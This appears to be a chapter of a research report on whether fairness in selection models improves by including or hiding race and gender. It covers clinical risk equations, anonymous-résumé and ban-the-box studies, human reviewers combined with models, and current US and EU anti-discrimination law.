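Switching to a race-free lung function calculator could raise annual disability payments by more than $1 billion for Black veterans and lower them by about $0.5 billion for White veterans. The Department of Veterans Affairs has questioned these estimates, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *How to cover the new race-free lung function calculator*. A new diagnosis can also do harm, because fire departments may reject applicants with poor lung function. The switch could change eligibility for such work for 2.3 million people.

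The two sets of equations predict symptoms, disease and death about equally well, so accuracy alone isn't enough to choose between them. The dispute is partly about what counts as normal. If dirty air or poor housing had damaged the lungs of some Black people in the reference data, a separate norm for Black people would count that damage as normal.

The older data's problems also remained after race was removed. *What Medicine Taught Us About Fairness and What It Missed* (2026) points out that the new equations use the same measurements as the 2012 version and average across its racial categories. At some sites, investigators had assigned everyone to the same race. The developers maintain that the weights based on these categories have little effect.

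### Uneven inputs in cancer screening

The race adjustment in the kidney equations lowered Black patients' priority, but adjusting for race can also raise it. *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities* (Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson, 2024) found this effect in a model of colorectal cancer risk, using data on 77,836 adults in the American South, 69% of them Black.

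Family history is a known risk factor for this cancer, but medical records contain it more reliably for some groups than for others. *Association of Disparities in Family History and Family Cancer History* found that its availability and completeness differed significantly by race among 522,105 primary care patients. The availability of other inputs also differs by race. In *Who Gets Re-ranked When a Clinical Model Gains New Data?* (2026), laboratory results were available within three hours for 79% of Black patients' visits and 85% of White patients' visits.

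In the cancer data, 5.9% of Black participants and 8.4% of White participants reported a family history, although a slightly larger share of Black participants developed the cancer within ten years (1.5% against 1.3%). Among White participants, the odds of cancer were 1.74 times as high for those who reported a family history as for those who didn't. Among Black participants, the ratio was 0.98, so a reported history was essentially no help in predicting cancer.

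A race-blind model has to give family history the same weight for everyone, which here was 1.26. When Zink and colleagues added race and let the weight differ by race, the Black share of the half of participants with the highest predicted risk rose from 66.1% to 74.4%. Black participants had about 72% of the cancers, so the race-blind model selected too few of them relative to their share of cancers, and the model with race selected slightly too many. The share of pairs ranked correctly, a measure of overall accuracy, rose only from 60.6% to 61.3%.

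Zink and colleagues conclude that under-reporting of family history was an important contributor to these results. Under-reporting alone can't explain the missing link with cancer. If 20% of Black participants really had a family history and the 5.9% who reported one were all correct, the unreported histories would raise the average risk of those with no reported history by only about 11%. A true ratio of 1.74 would then fall to about 1.57, still far above 0.98. Mistaken reports of a family history, or a real difference in how strongly it predicts cancer, must also have contributed.

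Family history also can't account for most of the rise in the Black share, because more than 90% of participants reported none. Among them, the aware model estimated that the odds of cancer were 1.38 times as high for Black people as for White people with otherwise similar files. Zink and colleagues attribute this higher risk to several factors, including differences in screening, access to care and environment. The example therefore supports including race, but for reasons beyond the quality of the family history data.

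### When adding race repeats the label's error

Including race helps only if the recorded difference between groups is close enough to the real one. Suppose equal numbers of Black and White patients have otherwise identical files, and 3% of the Black patients and 2% of the White patients have a certain cancer. Doctors diagnose every case among the White patients but miss some among the Black patients. The aware model, which uses race, learns each group's recorded rate, while the blind model learns the average of the two.

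| Black patients' cancers that doctors diagnose | Aware score, Black | Aware score, White | Blind score, everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| 80 | 2.4 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| 60 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 1.9 |

With 80% of cases diagnosed, the aware model understates the difference but still correctly ranks Black patients higher. With 60% diagnosed, it ranks them lower, and the blind model's tie is less wrong. The turning point is two-thirds, when both groups have the same recorded rate. **Adding race corrects the ranking when the real difference is larger than the error in recording it, and makes it worse when the error is larger.**

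A developer can't tell which row applies from the training data alone, because the label doesn't include the missing cancers. The developer needs a better measure of the outcome for at least some people in each group, like the one the IRS gets from its random audits. Zink and colleagues drew their cancer cases from surveys, registries and death records. Their results held when they changed the definition of the outcome, which makes a large recording error less likely but doesn't rule it out.

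### Why better risk estimates may change few decisions

Even when the recorded outcome is not skewed, adding race may make little practical difference. In *A Framework for Considering the Value of Race and Ethnicity*, Coots, Saghafian and colleagues (2025) compared risk estimates made with and without race for three diseases. They started with established models that used race. To approximate an ideal model without race, they averaged each person's predictions across races, weighting each race by how common it was among people with the same other risk factors.

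The blind estimates were often wrong by comparison. They understated Black people's risk of heart disease and lung cancer, for example, and overstated Asian people's risk of breast and lung cancer. But most people stayed on the same side of the threshold for treatment or screening.

| Decision | Risk threshold (%) | People with the same decision either way (%) | Extra benefit from using race, per 10,000 people | Benefit of the blind model, per 10,000 people |
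|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statins for heart disease | 7.5 | 98 | 2.0 | 388 |
| Drugs to prevent breast cancer | 1.67 | 97 | 0.49 | 11 |
| Scans for lung cancer | 2.0 | 95 | 1.76 | 158 |

One unit of benefit is the value of treating or screening one person who has, or would develop, the disease. The downside of treating anyone equals the threshold, so treating someone with risk *r* is worth *r* minus the threshold. With the 7.5% threshold for statins, a person with an 8.5% risk of heart disease gains 0.01 units from taking them. About 2% of heart-disease decisions changed, for an overall gain of 2 units per 10,000 people, which means the people affected were on average only about one percentage point from the threshold.

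Gains varied by group, but none exceeded 17 per 10,000 for any of the diseases. Coots and colleagues assumed that the models using race were accurate, which favours those models. They warn that with a biased label, adding race could make the estimates worse. Even an accurate label can leave out what matters most. Black women in the United States get breast cancer less often than White women but die from it at a 40% higher rate, so a model that predicts who gets the disease can give them low priority despite their higher risk of dying from it.

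These small gains may make it easier for doctors to give up race as an input, as American guidelines for heart-disease risk now do, according to Undark's *Medicine’s Move Toward Race-Neutral Risk Assessments* (2026). Using race helps more when treatment is scarce. Suppose that only people with a heart-disease risk above 12%, about a quarter of the total, could get statins. Someone just above that cut-off would gain about 0.045 units from treatment, so a mistake there would matter much more than one near 7.5%. Using race would add about 80 per 10,000 Black patients to the blind model's gain of 533. It would also move lower-risk Hispanic, Asian and White patients down the queue, and some of them would lose a treatment that would have helped them.

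## What happens when a person makes the final choice

Most selection models pass a score or a shortlist to a person, who usually has information that the model lacked. A recruiter reads the names on shortlisted files, and an interviewer meets the candidates. Even if the developer removed race or gender from the model, the reviewer can still favour or mark down candidates because of it. A reviewer who receives every file with a score can overrule the model in either direction, but can't add people the model left out if it passes on only a shortlist.

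### How a reviewer can undo blinding

Gillis, McLaughlin and Spiess (2021), in *On the Fairness of Machine-Assisted Human Decisions*, model a reviewer who wants to be accurate but exaggerates the difference between two groups. She knows each applicant's group. When she receives a prediction, she moves her own estimate towards it, and moves it further when more data support the prediction.

Suppose applicants from groups A and B have identical files, but those in A would average 71 on a later test of job performance and those in B 69. The reviewer expects 65 for A and 55 for B. A blind model trained on equal numbers from each group predicts 70 for everyone with this file. The reviewer learns that these applicants are better than she thought, but nothing about the difference between the groups, so she raises both estimates by the same amount. An aware model gives her a separate prediction for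 each group.

| | Group A | Group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| True average | 71 | 69 | 2 |
| Blind model alone | 70 | 70 | 0 |
| Aware model alone | 71 | 69 | 2 |
| Reviewer alone | 65 | 55 | 10 |
| Reviewer with blind model | 72.5 | 62.5 | 10 |
| Reviewer with aware model | 69.5 | 65.5 | 4 |

If an interview requires an estimate of at least 64, the reviewer with the blind model interviews only the applicant from A, but with the aware model she interviews both.

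The reviewer in the table gives the model three-quarters of the weight and her own belief one-quarter. In general,

gap with the aware model = (1 − w) × believed gap + w × true gap, where w = mτ² / (σ² + mτ²)

Here m is the number of training cases in each group, σ² is the variance of individual results within a group, and τ² measures how unsure the reviewer is about each group's average. With 48 cases per group, a σ of 20 and a τ of 5, w is 0.75. Gillis and colleagues prove that, with enough data, the blind model leaves a larger gap than the aware one under much weaker assumptions, as long as the reviewer isn't so certain that no data could change her mind.

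The blind model leaves the gap at exactly 10 because the reviewer is equally unsure about both groups. If she were certain that B averages 55, and a very large data set showed a combined average of 70, she would raise only her estimate of A, to 85, and the gap would widen to 30. If she were certain about A instead, she would raise her estimate of B to 75, which would put B ahead of A. The general theorem excludes this last case by assuming that the reviewer still believes A averages higher than B after learning the combined average.

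Under the formula, the aware model does better only when the reviewer exaggerates the difference. A reviewer who believed the groups were identical would end with no gap under the blind model and a gap of 1.5 under the aware one. The argument also covers only mistaken beliefs. A reviewer who simply prefers A may ignore better information about B. If the recorded outcomes understate B's performance, the aware model passes that error to the reviewer as if it were a fact about B.

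### Guessing maths scores with a model's help

Gillis and colleagues also ran an experiment, whose results they describe as preliminary. They paid 1,241 people recruited online to guess how well others had done on a six-question maths test. Participants saw each test-taker's age, gender and education, along with an average score for similar people. That average covered either men and women together or only the test-taker's own gender, chosen at random.

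Women had done better on the test. Participants who saw combined averages guessed that men had done better, while those who saw separate averages guessed that men and women had scored about the same. As the theory predicts, information about gender reduced the error.

The mechanism was different, however. Participants who saw combined averages rated men and women of similar age and education about equally. Women in the data were less likely to have a four-year degree, and participants apparently misjudged what education and age implied about women's scores. Separate averages increased the difference between the ratings of these matched men and women, in women's favour, and made the guesses more accurate. The experiment therefore supports giving reviewers group-specific information when they misread credentials, but it is weak evidence about reviewers with an outright bias against women. Participants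 were also guessing test scores for a small reward, which is very different from choosing an employee.

Reviewers may also pay more attention to information that a model leaves out. Gillis and colleagues cite Grimon and Mills (2022), who studied social workers predicting child maltreatment with an algorithm's help. The social workers focused more on information the algorithm did not consider, and child hospitalisations fell. Recruiters who know that a model ignores race could similarly focus more on race, with less welcome results, though the study of social workers did not test this.

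### Anonymous résumés in France

An employer can also hide applicants' identities from the reviewer. A French law of 2006 required anonymous applications, but the government never enforced it. Instead, the public employment service, Pôle Emploi, tried the idea with volunteers in 2009 and 2010. *Unintended Effects of Anonymous Résumés* (Behaghel, Crépon and Le Barbanchon, 2015) evaluates the trial.

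J-PAL's *Discrimination in Hiring and Anonymous CVs in France (CV Anonymes)* describes an experiment in which Pôle Emploi invited firms with more than 50 employees that had asked it to pre-screen applicants, and 62% accepted. For each job, an agent chose a pool of suitable applicants. A random draw then determined whether the firm received ordinary résumés or ones without the name, address, gender, nationality, photograph, age, marital status and number of children. The researchers followed 1,268 candidates for 598 jobs. They counted candidates as minorities if they were immigrants, had immigrant parents or lived in a deprived neighbourhood.

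Minority candidates were 2.4 percentage points less likely than others to get an interview with ordinary résumés, and 13 points less likely with anonymous ones. The gap in hiring also widened, by 3.7 points. According to The Connexion's *Anonymous CVs don't work*, minority candidates' chance of an interview fell from one in 10 to one in 22, while other candidates' chance rose from one in eight to one in six. Firms held about as many interviews as before, so anonymity shifted interviews from minority candidates to others.

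Behaghel and colleagues give two connected explanations. When names were visible, the firms that volunteered were already more likely to interview minority candidates than the firms that declined to take part. The volunteering firms also gave less weight to gaps in a minority candidate's work history, perhaps because they knew how hard it was for such candidates to find work. Without a name or address, they could not make that allowance.

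Suppose a career gap lowers an employer's rating by 10 points for most candidates but only 2 for minority candidates, who make up a fifth of the people with gaps. An employer who can't tell which candidates are minorities might deduct the average, 8.4 points, from everyone with a gap. Each minority candidate with a gap would then lose 6.4 points, and each other candidate with a gap would gain 1.6. Career gaps were more common among minority candidates in the trial, so minority candidates as a group would lose.

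Random assignment makes the result convincing for the firms that took part, but the trial can't show how a compulsory rule would affect the 38% that declined. At those firms, anonymity might have removed a bias against minority candidates instead of leniency toward them. J-PAL's *Unintended effects of anonymous resumes* makes the same point, and adds that the government still drew on the trial when it abandoned the policy in 2015.

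### Anonymous applications in Gothenburg

A Swedish trial had better results for the groups it was meant to help. In *Do anonymous job application procedures level the playing field?*, Åslund and Nordström Skans (2007) studied 3,529 applications for 109 municipal jobs in Gothenburg. Two city districts gave managers a standard form listing education and experience, and withheld the original applications until the managers had chosen whom to interview. A third district kept using ordinary applications.

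The table shows, in percentage points, how much more or less likely each group was to succeed than men or applicants of Swedish origin with similar qualifications.

| Group and stage | Ordinary applications | Anonymous applications |
|---|---|---|
| Women, interview | −6.0 | +2.8 |
| Women, job offer | −3.8 | +2.9 |
| Non-Western origin, interview | −8.9 | −0.4 |
| Non-Western origin, job offer | −2.1 | −2.4 |

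Anonymity removed the disadvantage at the interview stage for both groups, but only women received more job offers. IZA World of Labor's *Anonymous job applications and hiring discrimination* warns that anonymous applications may simply postpone discrimination. The figures for non-Western applicants fit that pattern but don't establish it. Only 167 applications in the whole study led to an offer, so a gain of 3 points for these applicants would be within the margin of error.

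The Gothenburg evidence is weaker than the French evidence in one respect, because nobody assigned the districts at random. The two that used anonymous applications had asked to take part. The third was poorer, with nearly half its residents born abroad, and its personnel office feared that anonymity would make it harder to recruit a diverse staff. Åslund and Nordström Skans adjusted for detailed differences in qualifications, but managers in the three districts may still have differed in ways the data don't record.

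The results of the two trials are compatible. Employers at the French firms had judged weak résumés less harshly when they knew who the candidate was, so minority candidates did worse when that information was removed. In Gothenburg's ordinary recruitment, the same information had counted against women and non-Western applicants. The effect of removing it depended on whether it had helped or hurt the applicants, as was the case for gender in lending and race in pretrial release.

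### Hiding criminal records

"Ban the box" laws stop American employers from asking about criminal records on application forms and usually postpone the question until late in the hiring process. Supporters hoped the laws would help people with records, particularly Black men, who are more likely to have one. But employers can still see or guess an applicant's race.

Agan and Starr (2018), in *Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Racial Discrimination*, sent about 15,000 online applications from fictitious young men to employers in New Jersey and New York City, before and after laws there barred employers from asking about criminal records on job applications. They varied whether the name was distinctively Black or White and whether the man had a felony conviction. At companies that had to remove the question, White applicants received 7% more callbacks than similar Black applicants before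 the laws took effect and 43% more afterwards.

Doleac and Hansen (2018), in *The unintended consequences of "ban the box"*, explain that White men with records gained most in that experiment, because employers seemed to assume that every White applicant had no record. Black men with records also gained, but Black men without records lost callbacks. Agan and Starr think employers overestimated how much conviction rates differ by race.

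The French employers could no longer see the information that had led them to excuse a career gap, and the American employers could no longer see the clean record that had allayed their suspicion of a young Black applicant. In both cases, hiding one fact changed how employers interpreted another, and this hurt the people whom the hidden fact had helped.

If so, giving employers more information should sometimes help a group they underestimate. Doleac and Hansen cite Wozniak (2015), who found that Black employment rose by 7–30% when employers required drug tests, with the largest effects for less-skilled Black men. A test let men who didn't use drugs prove it. But extra information doesn't always change a group's share. Autor and Scarborough (2008) found that personality tests helped one national firm choose more productive employees without changing the racial make-up of its workforce.

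The effect of ban-the-box laws on employment is much less certain than their effect on callbacks. Using Current Population Survey data from 2004 to 2014, Doleac and Hansen estimated that the laws lowered employment by 3.4 percentage points among Black men aged 25 to 34 without a college degree. Older Black men without degrees, who are less likely to have been in prison recently, became more likely to have a job. That pattern suggests employers were guessing which applicants had recent convictions, since a general dislike of Black workers would have hurt older men too.

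Two later studies cast doubt on the estimate. In *Revisiting the Unintended Consequences of Ban the Box*, Burton and Wasser (2025) corrected errors in the record of which places had which laws. The estimate from the Current Population Survey barely changed, but the American Community Survey, which has a much larger sample, showed no significant effect. They could not fully explain why the two surveys gave different results.

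In *Ban-the-Box Laws*, Kaestner and Wang (2024) extended the data to 2019, by which time many more laws covered private employers. They found a fall of three to four points for young Black men up to 2014, a rise of about two points after that, and no significant effect over the whole period. The early fall came mainly from laws that applied only to state government jobs. Kaestner and Wang find it implausible that such narrow laws had so large an effect, and suspect the result is spurious. Many employers may also ignore the laws. In the Minneapolis–St Paul area, 21% of businesses still had the criminal-record question on their forms in 2016.

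These results are compatible with the callback experiment, which measured companies that did remove the question. Employers can discriminate more at the first screening without a detectable change in national employment, especially if few jobs are affected or rejected applicants find work elsewhere. There is good evidence that hiding records widened the gap in callbacks, but the evidence that it reduced Black men's employment overall is now weak.

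### Whether managers choose to blind themselves

Few employers hide personal details from the people who screen applications. *Encouraging self-blinding in hiring* (Fath, Larrick and Soll, 2023) reports a survey of more than 800 human-resources professionals, 81% of whom had never worked for an employer that did this.

Fath and colleagues then asked 798 people with hiring experience to choose from a checklist the details they wanted for a mock hiring task. Five items were meant to be useful, such as skills and work experience, and two could bias a decision. Those two were race and gender for half the participants, and a name and a photograph for the rest. The table shows how often participants chose to see the potentially biasing items.

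| Condition | Biasing items chosen (%) |
|---|---|
| Had to tick what they wanted to see | 22.3 |
| Had to tick what they wanted to exclude | 32.1 |
| Choosing for another person | 21.4 |
| Choosing for themselves | 32.9 |
| Items were race and gender | 17.0 |
| Items were name and photograph | 37.3 |

Participants were about twice as willing to see a name and photograph as to see race and gender, although a photograph usually reveals both. They were also stricter about what other people should see, which suggests that they underestimated their own bias. An employer that wants blind screening would do better to leave names off by default than to rely on managers to remove them. A separate group of people with hiring experience rated even a supposedly useful item, the name of an applicant's college, as slightly more biasing than useful.

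Real managers might ask for more information than these participants did, since people in a study of bias may guess which answer looks good. The experiment also measured what people wanted to see and did not test whether those who declined the information would have chosen better employees. Voluntary blinding can also attract the employers who least need it, as it did in the French trial.

### How far the results apply to models

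The loss of context is the effect that applies most directly to models. A model that can't see race or gender has to give a career gap the same weight for everyone, as a French employer did with anonymous résumés.

The ban-the-box results apply less well to removing race from a model, because those laws hid criminal records, which help predict the outcome, and left race visible. The equivalent for a model would be to delete criminal records and keep race. By the omitted-variable formula, the coefficient on race would then include part of the records' effect. A model trained on accurate outcomes would use the racial difference in records found in its data rather than an employer's exaggerated impression of it, but one trained on employers' past callbacks could learn the exaggeration.

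The anonymous-résumé trials also hid identity from the person choosing, but many organisations hide it only from the model and then show names to the recruiter. This could disadvantage minority candidates at both stages. Suppose a blind model deducts 8.4 points for every career gap, which puts a minority candidate just below the cut-off. A sympathetic recruiter who would have deducted only 2 points never sees the file, while a recruiter who underrates minority candidates can still reject those who made the shortlist.

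## What the law allows a selection model to use

Rejected applicants in the United States can sue an employer for taking race into account (disparate treatment), which encourages employers to use race-blind models. They can also sue over a race-blind method that rejects their group far more often than others (disparate impact), so employers also have a reason to count results by group. Since 2025, the federal government has largely stopped enforcing the rule against disparate impact, but Congress has not repealed it, and private lawsuits and state laws keep it in use.

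### How the two rules conflict

Both rules bind employers through Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964. The Supreme Court first recognised disparate impact in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), and Congress added it to Title VII in 1991, according to Greenberg Traurig's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Regarding Disparate-Impact Liability*. Duke Power had required diplomas and test scores that kept out many more Black workers than White ones, and couldn't show that either requirement measured ability to do the jobs.

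Under the 1991 law, applicants must first show that a particular practice selects groups at markedly different rates. The employer can then defend the practice as job-related and necessary to the business. Even if that defence succeeds, applicants can win by showing that the employer refused to adopt an equally useful alternative with a smaller disparity. For a selection model, the alternative might be a different label or different inputs, and finding it requires data on which groups applicants belong to.

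Under a rule of thumb in federal guidelines from 1978, a group's selection rate is evidence of adverse impact if it is below four-fifths of the highest group's rate. In the hiring study, the lowest group's rate was 12% of the highest under the supervised model, 46% under the recruiters, 37% under the aware exploring model and 68% under the blind exploring model. All four are below the threshold, although blinding the exploring model brought it closer. The firm would then have to show that the model's choices related to the job, but it had performance ratings for only 180 hires.

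An employer that finds a disparity can't always legally undo it. New Haven, Connecticut, threw out the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because White candidates had done much better than Black ones. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court held that this was disparate treatment, because the city lacked strong evidence that it would have lost a disparate-impact case.

Credit law restricts lenders more tightly. The rules under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act generally forbid them to consider race or sex in any part of a credit decision, and lenders usually can't ask about either except for mortgages. Regulators and courts have also recognised disparate impact in lending, which is why lenders estimate applicants' race. In November 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which writes the rules, proposed dropping disparate impact from them.

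### The 2023 admissions ruling

In *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard*, the Supreme Court held that Harvard and the University of North Carolina acted unlawfully by considering applicants' race. The Constitution's Equal Protection Clause binds public universities, and Title VI of the Civil Rights Act covers private ones that take federal money. A college would now find it very hard to defend a ranking model that awards points for race.

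The Court still allowed colleges to consider what an applicant writes about how race has affected her life, if they tie it to her own character or abilities, but it warned them not to use essays to rebuild the system it had struck down.

The 2023 ruling did not decide what private employers may do under Title VII, and it did not overrule the Court's 1979 and 1987 decisions on affirmative action in employment. Those decisions allowed some voluntary plans that aimed to correct an imbalance in the workforce but not to maintain a fixed balance afterwards. However, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, has rescinded its guidance on such plans as inconsistent with the statute, according to Law360's *EEOC Scraps Long-Standing Affirmative Action Guidance*.

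### The federal retreat from disparate impact

In April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy* (2025). The order tells agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact rules, including the one in Title VII. It also directs them to reassess pending employment, credit and housing cases and existing court settlements that rely on those rules.

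Several agencies have since changed their own rules or practices:

- The Education Department rescinded its disparate-impact rule in July 2026 and will treat school policies as discriminatory only if the discrimination is intentional, as ABC News reported in *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026).
- The EEOC moved that month to end the yearly reports on workforce demographics that tens of thousands of private employers submit, according to ABC News' *US civil rights agency moves to end demographic data collection* (2026). Employers could still keep such records for themselves.
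- The Federal Trade Commission cut back its use of disparate impact in August, according to Appel (2026), in *FTC pares back disparate impact*.
- In October, the EEOC voted to rescind its 2012 guidance on screening applicants by criminal history, Colvin (2026) reports in *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance*.

The EEOC has also sent the White House a proposal to withdraw decades-old guidelines on avoiding unintended discrimination in hiring, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. These are probably the 1978 guidelines that contain the four-fifths rule. Withdrawing them would remove a familiar benchmark but would not change the 1991 law.

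The Justice Department takes a broad view of disparate treatment in the Office of the Attorney General's *Guidance for Recipients of Federal Funding Regarding Unlawful Discrimination* (July 2025). The department considers a neutral criterion unlawful if an organisation chose it because it correlates with race or sex, or uses it with the intent to help or hurt people on that basis. Its examples include recruiting from particular areas because of their racial make-up and favouring first-generation students to admit more people of a certain race.

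The department also lists as unlawful any rule requiring an interview slate to include a minimum number of candidates from particular racial groups. That would cover the Rooney Rule, which Komiyama and Noda found could end a learning trap. The guidance's recommended practices are not binding, and courts don't have to accept the department's reading of the law. Harvard EELP's *Environmental Justice Tracker* (2025) describes the guidance as prohibiting many activities that people had understood to be legal.

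### Mobley v. Workday

The best-known American lawsuit over hiring software shows why blinding is only a partial defence. Derek Mobley alleges that companies using Workday's software rejected him for more than 100 jobs, according to HR Dive (2026). He claims that the software had a disparate impact by race, age and disability. He argues that Workday is liable as an agent of the employers, not as his prospective employer, according to *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (Law and the Workplace, 2025).

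A federal court in California let the claims proceed in July 2024. In May 2025, it provisionally allowed the age claim to go forward as a nationwide collective action, which other applicants could join. In March 2026, Judge Rita Lin ruled that job applicants can bring disparate-impact claims under the federal age-discrimination law.

More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim. On November 10, 2026, Workday asked Lin to break up that group and to refuse to certify wider classes alleging race, sex, age and disability discrimination. She will hear both motions on March 9, 2027, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). No court has yet decided whether the software discriminated against anyone.

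Workday told HR Dive that its recruiting tools are not trained to use or even identify protected characteristics. If that is true, it helps Workday defend against a claim of disparate treatment but not one of disparate impact. The plaintiffs' amended complaint alleges that the tools used career interruptions and medical leave, which correlate with health conditions.

Missing group data can also make impact hard to prove. Workday argues that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data the plaintiffs obtained for the case doesn't include it. It also argues that recruiters at each employer made the decisions. It says the plaintiffs describe the same rejections and silence from the 112 employers that had switched on one of the disputed features as from nearly 500 that hadn't. If Lin accepts that the recruiters made the decisions, applicants may have to sue each employer separately,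 and few could afford to.

### State and city laws

Potomac Law's *Disparate Impact Under Fire* notes that many states have disparate-impact laws similar to the federal ones. Since January 2026, Illinois has barred employers from using artificial intelligence that has a discriminatory effect and from using postcodes as a proxy for protected groups. California's rules, in force since October 2025, apply its employment discrimination law to automated hiring tools and require employers to keep related records for four years. *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) reports that a Connecticut law that took effect in October 2026 prevents employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims.

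New York City instead requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to get an independent audit every year that compares selection rates by sex, race and ethnicity, and to publish a summary. The law sets no minimum ratio between groups' rates, so a tool can have a large disparity and still comply. Fines run up to $1,500 per violation per day.

The executive order directs the attorney general to look for grounds on which federal law overrides state disparate-impact laws. The order can't cancel those laws by itself, so an employer operating in several states still has reason to measure its results by group.

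### Is an aware model discriminatory in itself?

Pauline Kim, a law professor at Washington University in St. Louis, argues in *Race-Aware Algorithms* that the first question about a model that uses race should be whether it discriminates at all. She says many scholars start instead by asking whether affirmative action law can justify the model. The model would need the heavy justification that courts demand of affirmative action plans only if it discriminates.

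Kim points out that the law lets decision-makers pay considerable attention to race. An employer may recruit more widely to attract a more diverse pool, and the Supreme Court showed no concern about Texas's percent plan for university admissions, although legislators had adopted it to increase racial diversity. In her reading, courts object when a decision-maker uses individuals' race mechanically, in a way that consistently favours one group.

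Some models use race to weigh the same trait differently for different groups. Kim borrows a hypothetical from Dwork and colleagues in which the most talented students in one group study engineering and those in another study finance. A model that rewards finance for everybody would misjudge the first group. Letting the weight on finance vary by group would correct this without aiming for any particular share of each group among those selected. The change would help some members of each group and hurt others.

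She also questions whether a rejected White applicant could show that race caused the rejection. A developer who ignored race would still have had no single correct model, only a choice among many data sets, inputs and training methods, and the applicant might have been rejected under some of them. Lee and colleagues' resampling results support her point about chance.

The opposing case starts with two applicants whose files are identical except for race. If the model gives one a higher score and she gets the last interview, the other loses it because of his race. That holds even if a different model might also have rejected him, because the employer used this one. Title VII also lets a plaintiff establish a violation by showing that race was a motivating factor, even if other factors contributed.

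Accuracy may not justify using race or gender in a model. In *Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart* (1978), the Supreme Court ruled that an employer could not make women pay more than men into a pension plan, even though women on average live longer and so collect more. The statistics were correct, but Title VII protects individuals, and many women don't outlive the average man. A model that uses race or gender makes the same kind of inference from a group to one of its members.

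Kim cites another legal scholar, Jason Bent, who concludes that any race-aware model is on its face a violation that needs justification. The 2025 executive order attacks the impact rule itself, which gives employers a reason to build such models. It argues that the threat of liability "all but requires" businesses to consider race and balance their results, and that a law against discrimination therefore ends up requiring it. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *Trump's Executive Order* calls the order a fundamental misunderstanding of the law.

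For employers, the opposing case seems stronger when the model adds a fixed number of points for belonging to a group. Everyone in that group gains for the same reason, which is close to the mechanical use of race that Kim herself thinks courts forbid. Her argument fits weights that vary by group better, but *Manhart* is a serious obstacle even there. In 2022, before the Harvard ruling, she noted that no court had decided the exact question, and none appears to have done so since.

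### Four designs under American law

The table applies these arguments to an American employer.

| Design | Can two files that differ only in race get different scores? | Main legal risk |
|---|---|---|
| Race in both the prediction and the exploration bonus | Yes | Disparate treatment of the lower-scoring applicant |
| Race in training only | No | Training aimed at equal group shares |
| Race in audits only | No | How the employer responds to the audit |
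| Proxies chosen for their effect on group shares | No | The employer's reason for choosing them |

**Using race in both the prediction and the bonus** carries the most risk. In the earlier worked example, suppose a Black applicant and an Asian applicant both have the common degree and a predicted score of 0.10. With the bonus, the Black applicant scores 0.37 and the Asian applicant 0.16. If the cut-off is 0.30, only the Black applicant gets an interview, and race is the only difference between them.

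An employer could reply that the bonus rewards any rare trait and shrinks as the data grow, and might compare it to the temporary plans that the Supreme Court once allowed. But Title VII also bans adjusting scores on employment tests by race, and adding points for a rare race looks very much like an adjustment. Kim notes that a model that only reads résumés might not count as a "test". No court appears to have ruled on that question, or on an exploration bonus that depends on race.

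**Training-only designs** differ in their aims. Pope and Sydnor's averaging method doesn't aim for any group share, whereas the training in Lipton and colleagues' simulation moved the hiring rates of men and women closer together. Kim regards the law here as uncertain, but expects a developer to face less legal risk if it can give a substantive reason for a change, such as unreliable data, than if it simply adjusts the model until the groups have equal results. Many vendors advertise that their models don't use race when scoring, but that doesn't establish that the training was lawful.

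**Auditing** is the safest of the four, because the employer can keep race away from the model and the people who use it. Kim cites Justice Anthony Kennedy's view that schools may track enrolment and performance by race without triggering the strictest review. The risk comes from acting on the audit's results. She argues that *Ricci* shouldn't stop an employer from replacing a model for future applicants, because nobody has studied for it the way the firefighters studied for their exam. Discarding a ranking after seeing which race came out ahead would be closer to what New Haven did.

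The Justice Department's advice on audits is hard to follow consistently. The department tells organisations to evaluate rigorously whether their neutral criteria act as proxies for race or sex, which usually requires data on people's race and sex. It also tells them to focus on performance measures that make no reference to race or sex. An employer could try to do both by giving the audit to a separate team, but the guidance doesn't describe this.

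The Justice Department's position on **proxies chosen for their effect on group shares** conflicts with much of the existing case law. The department considers it unlawful to choose a proxy in order to help a racial group. In 2023, however, a federal appeals court upheld a selective Virginia high school's plan to reserve places for top students from each middle school. The challengers argued that the school board had adopted the plan to reduce the number of Asian American students. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2024, which left the plan in place but set no national precedent.

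If courts adopted the department's test, the same software could be lawful at one company and unlawful at another. Suppose two firms install Li and colleagues' blind exploring model, which gives points for unusual education and work histories. One wants to find good candidates its recruiters overlook, and the other wants to raise its Black and Hispanic share. An applicant would get the same score at either firm, but emails about the second firm's purpose could put it at legal risk. No court appears to have considered an exploration bonus adopted for that purpose.

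### What European Union law permits

The EU's data-protection regulation generally prohibits processing data on racial or ethnic origin, with exceptions such as explicit consent. Gender is not on its list of specially protected data, so an employer can audit a model for gender bias under the ordinary rules but must qualify for an exception to audit it for ethnic bias.

The AI Act, adopted in 2024, created such a basis for developers of high-risk systems, which include tools that filter job applications or assess creditworthiness. Article 10(5) lets them process data on ethnicity when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must first establish that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be sufficient. They must also restrict access to the ethnicity data, keep it from other parties, delete it once they have corrected the bias, and record why they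 needed it.

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed extending this permission to organisations that merely use AI systems, such as employers, and to systems that aren't high-risk. It also proposed replacing "strictly necessary" with "necessary". The resulting amendment took effect in July 2026 and postponed the Act's main duties for hiring and credit tools to December 2027. Companies that want to rely on the wider permission would have to check the amendment's final wording, because the proposal is not law.

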